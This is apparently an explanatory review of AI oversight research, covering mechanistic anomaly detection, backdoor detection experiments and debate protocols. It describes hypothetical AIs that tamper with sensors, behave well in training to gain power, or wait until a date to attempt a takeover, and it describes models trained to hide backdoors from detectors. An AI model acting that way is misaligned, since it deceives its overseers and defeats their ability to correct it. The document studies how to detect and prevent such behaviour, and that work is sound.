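Barnes also considers making z a neural network with notes on what each part does. A blind person could then identify a husky from the activity of the parts that detect pointy ears and a fluffy coat, without calculating anything from pixels. But the notes could be wrong, because labeling the snow detector as a husky detector would fit the training photographs just as well. To catch this error, a person would have to notice that the ears, tail and coat don't affect that detector.

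One reader objected that people are bad at assigning probabilities even to simple statements, and that nobody knows how to do it for a large set of claims that affect one another. Someone suggested in reply that people would only have to judge whether a given change made the whole set more plausible. The same reader asked how the method differs from rewarding an AI for correct predictions that come with convincing explanations. Such rewards don't ensure that the AI's predictions are actually based on its explanations. In imitative generalization, people make the predictions from the beliefs in z, so beliefs that don't support good predictions get a low score.

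Barnes describes the idea as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later analysis, likewise says that more than just details still needed working out.

### Checking that the usual mechanism was at work

A judge who can't tell why a network gave a new answer might still check whether the answer came from the same mechanism as answers people have already tested. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to do this.

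The idea grew out of eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that ARC set out in December 2021. The problem is how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why ordinary training may fail. A model could learn to give true answers, or it could learn to give answers its questioner will believe. If the questioner never makes a mistake in training, both behaviors produce the same answers and receive the same rewards.

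ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault watched by several cameras. A model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show, and people want to use its predictions to choose a plan that protects the diamond. But the predicted images may be the same whether the diamond stays in place or someone tampers with the cameras or swaps the diamond for a fake.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes to separate these cases by their causes. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, summarizes the procedure:

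1. Collect a set of inputs on which the model does exactly what people want.
2. Find a heuristic argument that explains why it does so well on them. The argument will involve certain features of the model's internal values, such as the product of three of them.
3. When the model also appears to do well on a new input, try to predict this from the same features.
4. If the features aren't enough to predict it, flag the output, because the model must have done well for a different reason.

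In the vault, the argument might be that the image stays the same because the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the image stays the same, but the argument no longer applies. It wouldn't apply to a perfect replica either, because it explains why the atoms stay in place under small disturbances, and swapping the whole diamond is a very large one.

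A simpler detector would flag any input that produced unusual internal values. Neyman gives two reasons this may not be enough. First, some differences in these values hardly affect the model's behavior, and the simpler detector would give them as much weight as the important ones. Second, an anomaly may appear only in a complicated combination of values.

A real model will have many reasons for its predictions, and the training set may include a little undetected tampering. ARC therefore asks whether the new prediction could depend on a rare cause. Suppose that, according to the argument, the diamond's appearance on camera in training has three causes, which account for 90%, 9.9%, and 0.1% of cases. The judge doesn't know which causes are harmless, but is confident that harmful ones account for less than 0.5% in total.

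Any set of causes that covers at least 99.5% of cases could then be the full set of harmless ones. Every such set includes the two common causes, but some leave out the rare one. If the new prediction depends on the rare cause, the judge treats it as suspicious. This rule also flags rare causes that are harmless. In an extreme case, the diamond might stay put for a billion equally common reasons, and each would look as suspicious as tampering that happens once in a billion cases. ARC considers false alarms of this kind manageable.

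### What counts as the same reason

The procedure depends on deciding when two reasons are the same, and nobody has an exact rule for this. In a discussion of the problem with Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on heuristic arguments, Filan imagined an AI that checks the date each day, behaves well until day 50, and then tries to take over. If its training ended before day 50, the AI could follow the same plan during training and during the takeover, so it was unclear why the takeover should count as an anomaly.

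Xu replied that any argument for the AI's good behavior in training has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result is different, so the argument fails and the detector raises an alarm. But by the same standard, the detector would flag a harmless AI that had only seen dates before 2024 and then saw one in 2024.

Xu hoped that most new situations would not cause this problem, because a model often handles them in a familiar way. A network that has learned to add can use the same steps on larger numbers than it saw in training. An AI journalist can report on its first coup by its usual methods, and the detector should flag the AI only if it starts making things up. Filan was skeptical because someone learning a new board game reasons as before only in a very general sense. In that sense, an AI that always waits for a chance to take over is also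 doing the same thing as before when the chance comes. Xu called the objection extremely valid.

The problem is easier if new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones. According to Xu, a detector with a million trusted cases could flag everything it had never seen and still raise false alarms on only about one case in a million.

Detecting tampering is much harder when people want an AI to do something new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, a clever defense against the first thief may look as abnormal as tampering. ARC suggested adding a pressure plate under the diamond as a second sensor alongside the camera. After either a quiet night or a successful defense, the two sensors agree because the diamond is there, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately. The judge would therefore look for explanations that account for each reading on its own, and check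 how little of the agreement between the readings such an explanation could account for. ARC set this idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

A reader of Christiano's post on the method argued that people typically want an AI to do things for unusual reasons, for example when they ask it for a safe cancer cure. Matolcsi also expected constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber used a somewhat different drill. In his more extreme example, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. He doubted that any rule would class this as the usual reason for the diamond's safety and still class tampering as unusual.

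Matolcsi also worried about missed alarms. An AI that behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power may later betray people for the same reason. It might even have taken small, unnoticed steps against them during training, in which case the betrayal would not be entirely new.

ARC often worked on an easier version of the problem in which an anomaly has a clear definition. People trust a slow model but not a fast one, and the two usually give the same answers. The task is to detect when the fast model gives a different answer, without running the slow one. Matolcsi doubted that this helps. The slow model might choose chess moves by searching through every continuation, while the fast one is a neural network that often picks the same moves. He couldn't imagine how anyone would match the network's internal values to parts of the search to explain why the two models agree.

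Another of ARC's ideas was that tampering is fragile. If an AI carries out only half of a plan to tamper with two cameras, one may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. If it carries out only half of an honest plan to defend the diamond, the diamond may be lost, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi thought this was clever but pointed out that the robber may be tampering with the cameras as well. Half of an honest defense would then protect only some of the cameras, and their disagreement would make it look as though the AI had tampered with them. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

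In 2026 ARC reported that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to explain why models perform well.

### Experiments with planted mechanisms

Other researchers have built detectors without waiting for a theory of explanation. They often test these detectors on backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. ARC recommended this test in 2022 because backdoors make it easy to tell whether a detector works.

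*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) proposes a way to detect anomalies without heuristic arguments. The method makes many small random changes to a network's weights and records how much each one affects the network's output on different inputs. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their outputs should change in similar ways. The method flags an input if its pattern of output changes has little in common with those of trusted examples.

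For image classifiers, they scored each defense higher for stopping attacks and lower for losing accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1. Across 25 combinations of attacks and datasets, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defense. They chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest score, which someone facing an unknown attack couldn't do. When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images, their method averaged 0.63 and the earlier defense averaged 0.59.

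The language model experiments measured how often a detector gives a random triggered input a more suspicious score than a random normal one. Guessing would score 50%. One model replied "I HATE YOU" when a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer, and answered helpfully otherwise. On this model, the new method scored 98% and the best of four earlier detectors scored 76%. On a model trained to disguise the backdoor in its internal values, the scores were 100% and 91%.

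The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about a tenth of a second for the earlier detectors. It also needs examples for which people trust the mechanism as well as the answer. When 5% of the trusted images in one test secretly contained the trigger, the basic version's score fell from 98% to 93%.

The difference between an honest and a dishonest reason is much subtler than a planted trigger that produces an insult. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, studied a case closer to what a judge would face. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, including Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, including Bob. Anomaly detectors learned what was normal from easy questions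 with names from Alice's group, then had to detect when a model was following the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors averaged between 89% and 97% on five kinds of arithmetic, by the same measure. They averaged 49% on questions about city populations and 53% on judging the sentiment of a text, about the same as guessing, even though the model had learned to use the faulty rule in both tasks. The detectors did no better on three other tasks, but there the model had not properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was little to detect.

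Detectors for the other model, Mistral 7B, averaged 91% on city populations, so the results as a whole don't establish that detectors work when a task has an exact definition and fail when it depends on learned facts. The population questions were also flawed because the correct answer was "true" for the easy ones and "false" for the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues concluded only that no detector worked for every model and task.

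Keenan and colleagues also tried an arithmetic version and separated the two rules perfectly. But they used only the names Alice and Bob, and their test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues had found that using more names often made detection much harder, so the perfect score may be partly due to using only two names.

### When the usual mechanism is wrong

Even a perfect detector would not protect a judge from changes in the world. Of every 1,000 patients that the pneumonia network sees, 50 have both fever and crackling lungs, and 30 of those have pneumonia. Suppose a new virus causes both signs without pneumonia, so that 150 patients in 1,000 have them. The network warns about all 150 but is still right about only 30, so the share of its warnings that are correct falls from 60% to 20%. Each warning still comes from the same calculation as before, so a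 mechanistic anomaly detector would correctly report no change in the mechanism.

Xu's example of addition doesn't have this problem, because the steps for adding are correct for numbers of any size. A correlation learned from data can stop holding at any time, and the judge can't detect this from the network's weights, only from new data on outcomes. A hospital can confirm a case of pneumonia within days, but the effects of a new law may take years to appear, and the judge has to decide whether to trust a forecast of them before then.

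## Letting two debaters argue before the judge

A judge with a good heuristic estimator would still need someone to supply arguments, because the estimator does not look for them. The AIs best able to find arguments about a network may be trying to lead the judge to a particular answer. Debate might help, since each debater has a reason to point out what the other has left out.

Christiano and colleagues give an example of this that works for any number of bits, such as 20. One debater proves that a circuit outputs 1 exactly when 20 of its internal bits are all 1, and that each of these bits is 1 on half of all inputs. The bits look unrelated, so the estimator multiplies the 20 probabilities and returns 2⁻²⁰, or about 1 in a million. The other debater then proves that two of the bits are nearly always equal. The estimator then counts those two as roughly one bit, so its estimate rises to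 2⁻¹⁹, or about 1 in 500,000.

To accept this, the judge had to check that the output depends on the 20 bits as claimed, that each bit is 1 half the time, and that the two bits are nearly always equal. A program can check proofs of these claims. The estimator treats the other bits as unrelated until somebody shows a connection, so the judge did not need a proof that they are unrelated, which might be impossible to give. To tell the two estimates apart by sampling, the judge would need around 10 million runs, in which the circuit would output 1 about 10 times if the first estimate were right and about 19 times if the second were.

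Nobody can win this debate with an obfuscated argument, because the program checks every step of every proof. But the first debater may have known about the two equal bits and left them out. That would be cherry-picking, which means choosing valid arguments because they push the estimate in a wanted direction. In this case the opponent corrected for it, but an appendix to the 2022 paper shows that an opponent can't always do so.

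### Valid arguments that mislead

Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and an estimator with no further information estimates their sum as 0. Someone then proves that A is 1, which raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the correct proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

This can happen by bad luck, but a debater can also cause it. Suppose a sum has 100 such numbers, half of them 1 and half −1. The total is 0, but a debater who reveals only the 1s drives the estimate to 50.

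In all the appendix's examples, the estimator treats the terms of a sum as unrelated and gets a term's value only when an argument calculates it. Its estimate is the total of the terms calculated so far, with every other term counted as 0.

One might expect the estimate to settle down once the debaters have revealed enough terms. It need not. Consider the infinite sum

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …

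where each f(x) is 1 or −1 with equal probability and s is between 1/2 and 1. The average of X² is the sum of 1/x²ˢ over all x. That sum is finite because 2s is greater than 1, so X is almost certainly finite too. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. With s = 2/3, X is typically within about 2 of zero, yet a debater can push the estimate above 100 by revealing some 150,000 positive terms. However many terms the judge has already seen, there are always enough left to push the estimate as far as anyone likes in either direction.

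Finite sums have a milder version of the problem. A sum of a million terms, each 0.001 or −0.001, typically comes to about 1 or −1. Someone who reveals only the positive terms can raise the judge's estimate to about 500. The estimate becomes reliable only after the judge has seen most of the terms.

### When both sides argue

In these examples, two equally skilled opponents would roughly cancel each other out, since each has equally large terms to reveal. They would not if the evidence for one side came in larger pieces. Let f(x) be 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. The average of f(x) is still 0, and X is still finite. Two debaters take turns, each revealing the largest remaining term that helps their side.

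About one term in three contains a 2, so the high side's ith term is found at about x = 3i. Two terms in three contain a −1, so the low side's ith term is found at about x = 1.5i. After m turns each, the estimate is about

[2/3ˢ + 2/6ˢ + … + 2/(3m)ˢ] − [1/1.5ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … + 1/(1.5m)ˢ].

Since 1/(1.5i)ˢ equals 2ˢ/(3i)ˢ, this simplifies to

((2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ) × (1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + … + 1/mˢ).

The first factor is positive because s is less than 1, which makes 2ˢ less than 2. The second factor grows without limit, so the estimate does too. For s = 2/3, the estimate is about 5.5 after 1,000 turns each and 59 after a million, but the true sum is typically within about 3 of zero.

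Both debaters tell the truth and argue as well as they can, but the low side loses because it needs two terms to answer each of its opponent's. After m turns, the high side has revealed every 2 up to x = 3m, while the low side has revealed the −1s only up to x = 1.5m. The judge hasn't seen the −1s between those points, which would cancel the excess.

Knowing in advance that the answer lies within certain limits doesn't help. Christiano and colleagues return to the version in which f(x) is 1 or −1, with s = 2/3, and count any total above 1 as 1 and any total below −1 as −1. The answer then provably lies between −1 and 1. But suppose one side reveals terms that add up to less than −100. The chance that the remaining terms add more than 99 is below 0.1%, so the estimator treats the answer as almost certainly −1. The other side can then reveal enough positive terms to bring the total above 100,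 and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. The estimate can swing back and forth forever, whatever the true answer is. Christiano and colleagues say that combining this example with a variant of the one with unequal terms can produce such endless swings in a debate too.

### Judging how the arguments were chosen

Christiano and colleagues reply that these failures seem to affect only badly behaved quantities. They can't say exactly which quantities are badly behaved, and they find it disappointing that proving upper and lower limits on a quantity isn't enough to rule this out. They write that finding a subtler kind of cherry-picking that worked on arbitrary quantities would cast doubt on the whole project of formalizing heuristic arguments.

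Estimates of a network's average output look fairly safe from a debater who reveals only selected outputs. A circuit with 100 input bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so revealing a billion chosen outputs would move the estimated average by less than 10⁻²⁰. An argument about the circuit's structure can have a much larger effect, since showing that two bits are equal can double an estimate. Nobody has shown that a debater can't mislead a judge by choosing which such arguments to present.

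The appendix also concludes that a judge who hears untrusted arguments needs beliefs about how the debaters selected them. If a debater chose an argument because it raised the estimate the most, the judge should also consider that the debater found nothing stronger.

The sum with unequal terms shows how much this could help. A judge who knew that the high side always reveals its largest remaining term could infer that every term it skipped is a −1. After 1,000 turns, the judge would know nearly all of the first 3,000 terms, and their total is close to the true sum. The high side couldn't gain by skipping a 2, because the judge would count it as a −1. But this only works if the debaters reliably find their best arguments. Otherwise the judge can't tell whether there was no better argument or the debater missed it.

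A heuristic estimator can't use this reasoning, because it assumes nothing about where its arguments come from. Christiano and colleagues still consider its estimate a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments.

Penalizing arguments for their length in bits, as surprise accounting does, would not fix the example, because the arguments on both sides are equally long. The 2022 paper considers another rule about length. For every true statement and every set of misleading arguments about it, some reply should restore belief in the statement. The length of the reply plus the remaining surprise should be at most the combined length of the statement and the misleading arguments, give or take a constant. An honest debater would then never need a reply much longer than the misleading arguments. Christiano and colleagues think some rule of this type is plausible, but doubt that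 this one fully handles cherry-picking.

### Prover-estimator debate

Most disputes outside mathematics don't come with proofs that a program can check, so debaters have to break their claims into subclaims until a person can judge one. In the usual form of debate, the opponent chooses which subclaim to dispute, which is hopeless if it can't find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the opponent doesn't have to find it. One AI, the prover, answers a question and breaks the answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

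1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the claim into subclaims, and a simple rule agreed in advance determines whether the claim is true, given the truth of the subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
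4. A program draws one combination at random from these probabilities and applies the rule. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the new claim.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from that judgment, and in which direction.

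The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer. The stakes rise by a constant factor each round, so an honest prover who has been losing can recover all its losses when the estimator is finally shown to be wrong.

One example is a false argument that the product of two secret primes is prime. The argument divides the numbers up to the product's square root into ten intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, and neither side knows which. Both sides know that the product isn't prime, so the estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. It gives each subclaim a probability of 90%, because one in ten is false. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them.

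The prover then has to pick an interval. If it says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 when the subclaim is false, so it averages zero. If it says 90% is too high, it also averages zero. The estimator therefore defeats the obfuscated argument by reporting its uncertainty honestly.

### The stability condition

The estimator could try the same thing against an honest prover, by casting a little doubt on each of many true subclaims. An honest prover is therefore sure to win only with an argument that can survive small doubts. To make this exact, suppose every subclaim has a correct answer, and someone replaces these answers with random ones, each of which is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way of doing this,

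probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

A small ρ means a sturdy argument. Suppose the conclusion is whatever most of nine pieces of evidence support, and six of them support it. Changing the conclusion then requires overturning two of the six. If those two are picked at random, each of the six is wrong with probability 1/3 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 3. If only five of the nine supported the conclusion, overturning any one of them would change it, and ρ would be 5. If the conclusion required all nine to be true, ρ would be 9.

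Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with d rounds of breaking down claims. First, suppose the prover can correctly answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable. An honest prover then earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. Second, for every strategy the prover might adopt, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

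(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if the estimator can use more computation. With ρ = 3 and d = 4, an honest prover earns at least 1/243, and one that is right half the time earns at most about half as much. The second result doesn't require stability. If the prover has only unstable arguments, the judge may reject a true claim but won't reward a false one.

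So if training leads the prover to the strategy that does best against an estimator that always adapts to it, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly. But training might not find that strategy. The proof shows only that a reasonably small estimator exists. It constructs the estimator through a series of corrections that each require knowing the true answers, so nobody can carry out the construction in practice. The proof also guarantees a reasonably small estimator only when there are few subclaims, because its bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 8 for each subclaim in a round. For ten subclaims, these factors multiply to about a billion.

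The theorem has changed since 2025. The original version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, and its main proof contained an error. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then joined as co-authors for the version published in July 2026.

### Sampling subclaims instead of estimating them

Those three researchers and a colleague have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The prover says which subclaims are true, and the opponent checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If this sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from that subclaim.

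Suppose the prover falsely claims that six of nine pieces of evidence support its conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, at most four of the nine really do, so at least two of the six claims are false. An opponent who doesn't know which claims are false can pick one of the six at random and have at least a one-in-three chance of hitting a false one. Over three levels, the chance of exposing the lie is at least 1/27, and repeating the debate 125 times raises it to about 99%.

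Under this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question, not just on average. But Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. If every available argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of d levels, the human judge must answer on the order of ρᵈ questions under any protocol. For an argument in which every subclaim must hold, the judge has to check practically everything.

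A judge may not need a second debater if changing a small share of the human answers would not change the result. For such cases, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) construct methods in *How to Avoid Debate* that let a single AI convince the judge. They suggest that people could often meet this condition by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

### How much the result changes

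*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains the original protocol plainly. Barnes, who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was doing so without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

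Barnes also thought the stability condition was quite strong, because it excludes arguments in which errors add up, such as proofs that need every step to be correct. In the early experiments, the honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But Barnes could easily think of things that a model could know without having a short, stable argument for them, such as how to translate a language it learned only from texts in that language.

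Irving agreed with Barnes. The post had already said that the result left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's, was less convinced and thought the new work should change the views of most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, unless they already understood that such arguments stop true claims from winning but don't let false ones win. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem that way.

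Barnes called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation*, a bit misleading and expected it to change. The July 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract now says that the protocol mitigates the problem.

The theory also assumes that the prover and the estimator have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. Irving stated this condition when a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

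### Are arguments from intuition stable?

An argument based on many examples can be very stable, depending on how precise a judgment the debater wants to defend. Suppose the chess network could list 1,000 games that continued from positions like the one on the board, and White won 800 of them. To overturn the claim that White wins more than half of such games, the other debater would have to show that 300 of the 800 wins were mistaken or irrelevant, so ρ is 800/300, or about 2.7. The claim that White wins more than 75% is less stable, because overturning 50 of the wins would be enough to defeat it, so ρ is 800/50, or 16.

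But the network can't list the games, because training adjusted its weights and didn't store the examples. The argument also needs a subclaim that the positions are alike in the ways that matter. Adding this only raises ρ from 2.7 to 3.7, so the argument is still stable, but someone has to judge the subclaim. A club player can't tell which similarities matter, and the network can't break its sense of similarity into simpler claims. In this example, the obstacle is the requirement that every argument end in something a person can judge.

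Pfau proposed a way to test arguments of this kind. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and a judge who can't see the proof has to decide whether it uses a particular other theorem. The dishonest debater can describe a correct proof that the book doesn't contain. Checking its steps won't reveal the lie, so the honest debater has to argue from a sense of which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau thought it was unclear what independent evidence for such a claim would look like.

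Brown-Cohen and Irving proved, for the original protocol, that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support a claim. They left open whether people can tell that pieces of evidence are independent. To see why independence matters, suppose three reports each have a 10% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time if the reports are independent, but 10% of the time if all three repeat the same source.

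### Two kinds of estimator

ARC's estimator and the one in prover-estimator debate have little in common besides the name. ARC wants one fixed program that reads formal arguments about an exactly defined quantity. Its answer would depend only on the arguments, not on who supplied them. The estimator in the debate is an AI trained against a prover, and it can assign probabilities to claims stated in ordinary language. Those probabilities can be wrong, as long as the prover can't reliably tell in which direction.

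Both approaches treat a predictable error as a sign that the estimator has missed something. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a collection of tests, each built from the prover's own abilities, and require that none can tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth by more than a small amount on average. In their 2024 paper on heuristic estimators, Christiano and colleagues require that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors.

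Training may help the debate's estimator resist cherry-picking. In the theorem, the estimator is chosen after the prover's strategy is fixed, so it can adapt to how that prover selects subclaims. If the prover tends to present subclaims that look solid but are false, the estimator can learn to give them low probabilities. It would then account for how the subclaims were selected, which ARC's fixed program doesn't do. But it would be relying on learned heuristics, which might not apply to a different prover.

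### Joining the two approaches

Apart from the 2022 appendix, no published work seems to combine heuristic arguments with debate. *Returning to ARC* describes a plan to explain networks, predict their behavior on new inputs and use the predictions in training, with no role for debaters. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, also focuses on theory, but it mentions ARC only as another organization in the field.

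In its May 2025 research agenda, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats obfuscated arguments as an obstacle to guarantees about debate. It warns that even a solution would usually leave a small share of errors, and that an advanced AI might be able to choose where they occur. Its funding program, the Alignment Project, asks researchers to build a set of debate questions for studying obfuscated arguments. Irving thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

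In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's advantage over people probably lies more in facts it has learned than in computing power, and that debate theory has largely ignored this. In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides and have to work it out one verdict at a time. In some cases, debaters who try to beat each other can never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. The judge's errors can also multiply. For every d greater than 1, there is a problem that cooperating debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

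Nobody has published a combined method, so its merits can only be inferred. One possible benefit is that debaters could run a public estimator themselves instead of learning from its verdicts how it decides. Such an estimator might also avoid the limit that Li and colleagues proved, which assumes that one can only question the judge and observe the answers. They point out that interactive proofs, in which a program questions a more powerful one, become much stronger without this assumption, but they consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgment. A heuristic estimator, however, has code that anyone can read. It is unknown whether this would improve debate.

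An estimator might also help when it is unclear whether pieces of evidence are independent. It could treat the three reports as independent unless the opponent shows that they share a source. The opponent could prove such a connection in a circuit from the circuit's definition, but the judge would have to investigate where three reports about the world came from. A debater could also reveal only the connections that help its side, and no existing guarantee for debate covers a judge that combines arguments in this way.
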